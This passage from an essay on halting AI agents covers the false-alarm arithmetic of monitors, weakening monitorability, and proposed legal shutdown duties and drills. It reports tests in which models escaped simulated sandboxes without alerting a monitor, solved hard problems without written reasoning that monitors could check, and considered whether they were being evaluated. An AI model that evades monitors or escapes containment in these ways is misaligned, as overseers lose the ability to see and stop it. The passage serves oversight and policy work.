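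An automatic stop avoids the human delay but acts on false alarms too. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor detects 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. If every alert caused a stop, the result would be

| | Sessions | Stopped | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 | – |

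Only about 1% of the stops would be warranted, even though the monitor is very accurate, because dangerous sessions are so rare.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what a stop costs. Let p be the probability that the alert is correct, H the harm that the stop would prevent and C the cost of stopping wrongly. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C ÷ (C + H). With p at about 1%, the harm prevented has to be roughly 100 times the cost of a wrongful stop.

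Pausing one session can easily meet this condition. If a break-in would cost $10 million and a wrongful pause costs $50 in lost work and checking, pausing is worthwhile even if only one alert in 200,000 is correct. The thousand false alarms would cost about $50,000. An automatic pause is sensible, provided it also suspends the session's credentials and its helpers.

If an hour's outage costs $2 million, halting the whole service would require an alert with at least a 17% chance of being correct. The first alarm has only a 1% chance. Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 2% of the false ones. About nine dangerous sessions and 20 harmless ones would remain, so the chance that an alert is correct would rise to 31%. The shutdown could wait for this check because the suspect session would already be on hold.

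Even 31% may not justify halting everything. If only one session is dangerous and it is already paused, halting a million others prevents no further harm. H should include only the harm that would remain after the narrower stop, so a wide stop also needs evidence that the danger has spread, such as several sessions using the same stolen password. Evidence that a single agent had taken over the server all the sessions depend on would be enough, because pausing its session wouldn't undo the takeover.

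A person could do the second check, but reviewing the roughly 1,010 alerts at 15 minutes each would take about 250 hours, and about 99 in 100 would be false. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may start dismissing the real ones, as the testers of Claude Code's permission prompts did after fifty or more requests. A developer could measure whether reviewers still catch faults by planting some among the alerts.

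### Monitors are getting less to work with

The example assumes that the monitor detects 99% of dangerous sessions, but a developer may not know the true rate. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the share of successful attacks that got past a single monitor ranged from 0.2% to 23% as the testers changed their way of generating attacks.

Detection may also become harder with each generation of models. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews, described ways this could happen. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening. The technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were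 weakening "faster than we anticipated".

One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning when they work on hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without showing any working. These problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that any earlier model in the tests could solve this way would take about six. A monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning can't check steps the agent leaves out.

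AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unidentified newer model, so it hasn't risen with every new model. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards.

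The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This suggests that stronger sandboxes are useful even if some agents can escape them, because a difficult escape gives the monitor more to detect.

If the monitor in the earlier example detected only 55% of dangerous sessions instead of 99%, it would miss four or five of the ten. But total alerts would fall only from about 1,010 to about 1,005, because nearly all of them are false. A developer that tracked only the number of alerts wouldn't notice that its monitor had become much worse. Planted faults would reveal the change, especially if the controllers varied them.

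凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This is another reason to plant scripts rather than models.

The findings also support using triggers that don't require anyone to interpret an agent's intentions. An isolated machine should have no outside connections, so any such connection can trigger a stop. So can an unexpected administrator account or the loss of the monitor's signal. Hemingway retells an account of four research agents that ran for eleven days while every health check showed them working normally. Two of them were sending each other messages in a loop, and the operator noticed only when the bill reached $47,000. A spending limit would have stopped them much sooner, even if nobody had noticed the loop.

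Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that nobody can contain or control what they can't see. The first point fits AISI's results, but the second is slightly overstated, because a time limit ends a session whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, as a time-out did in Mythos 5's accidental break-in. Shorter limits would have ended some of the runs earlier, but they would also interrupt legitimate long tasks.

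凤凰网 reports that AISI found monitoring still helps when dangerous behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but cautions that many of the methods are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well. A developer should therefore avoid making every stop depend on the same monitor.

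### The duties that Perez proposes

Perez proposes laws that would support several of the seven claims. Every company that controls a point where an agent can be halted would have to stay able to halt it, and do so when ordered. Before an agent is deployed, all the companies needed to stop it would have to agree on a binding plan.

His example of what happens without one is Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant later said the coalition couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit. An AI agent could likewise depend on several companies in different countries, and a single company that refused to act could keep it running.

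Perez proposes letting the responsible agency, in an emergency, order cloud companies, model hosts and the services that carry an agent's requests to interrupt a specific activity. Each order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users and state the conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and affected companies could seek a prompt review.

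These restart conditions would improve on the AI Kill Switch Act, which has none. The expiry date protects companies from an indefinite shutdown based on weak evidence. But if the order expired while investigators were still looking for the cause, the company could restart a dangerous system without repairing anything. After a confirmed break-in, it might be safer to keep the narrow stop in place until the company passes the agreed test, unless a court lifts it sooner.

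Perez would also require a mechanism independent of the agent to authenticate and carry out each stop command, which is a sound answer to the failures in ShutdownMod.

Other parts of the proposal assume that some stops will fail. Physical equipment controlled by an agent would need a manual control that anyone present could use to stop it safely. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without AI. Some actions would become final only after a delay. For example, banks would hold transfers before settlement, and deletions would be reversible at first. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they could restore them.

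Drills would give lawmakers a measurement they need to set the delay. If a bank's slowest drill took 50 minutes from the fault to the confirmed stop, a 30-minute hold on large transfers would be too short, and a two-hour hold would leave a reasonable margin. Without that measurement, the bank might choose a delay that inconveniences customers and still doesn't give staff enough time to act.

But the only test in these proposals is for restoring records. Perez doesn't propose requiring companies to practise the shutdown itself, so a company could claim to maintain the ability to stop an agent without having tried it. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to carry out the decision. That criticism is only partly fair to Perez, whose joint plan covers implementation but could go untested. The law could require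 the companies that share a plan to practise it together in front of a witness.

There are already some candidates for that role. Perez wants outside evaluators to have legal rights to inspect models and safety evidence, contest the developer's findings and obtain answers from the supervising authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside developers, with the same access as employees and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to do this, but only voluntarily. In 2027 Connecticut will start a pilot, also voluntary for developers, in which up to five approved organisations can check whether AI models meet risk standards.

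### Are the drills worth the disruption?

Shutdown drills take time from other work, and halting a live service would inconvenience people who get no immediate benefit from the test. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage, and this applies to practice stops as well as real ones.

A company can test most of the path without affecting customers. The planted program can trigger real alerts, page the real on-call staff and require them to revoke real but harmless credentials, while everyone else's sessions continue. If each monthly drill took ten people three hours, the total would be 360 hours a year, about a fifth of one full-time job. Preparing the first exercise would take much longer, but this is still little work for a company running millions of agents. The drills are harder to justify for a small firm whose agent only drafts marketing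 emails, and a legal duty should depend on what an agent could damage.

Practising a stop of the whole service is more disruptive. It is least disruptive before a model's release, when no customer depends on it. Afterwards, a developer can move traffic away from one cluster and halt that cluster completely. This won't prove that a worldwide stop would work, because an instruction that reaches one region may fail in another, but repeating the test in each region would reveal many of the faults. Customers such as hospitals could use an announced outage to practise running their minimum service, starting with one department and keeping the AI system available in case patients need it.

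Frequent drills could also make responders assume that the next real alarm is another exercise. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring responders to complete every stop, even when they suspect a drill. An intruder might exploit the confusion, so the controllers need a private way to tell their own planted items from anything else on the network. If responders find something the controllers didn't plant, the controllers should intervene at once.

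Bringing the service back may be the riskiest part of a large drill, since a service with many connected parts may not restart properly. That risk is a good reason to begin with one cluster, but not to avoid practising, because staff who fear they can't restart the service will also hesitate to stop it in an emergency.
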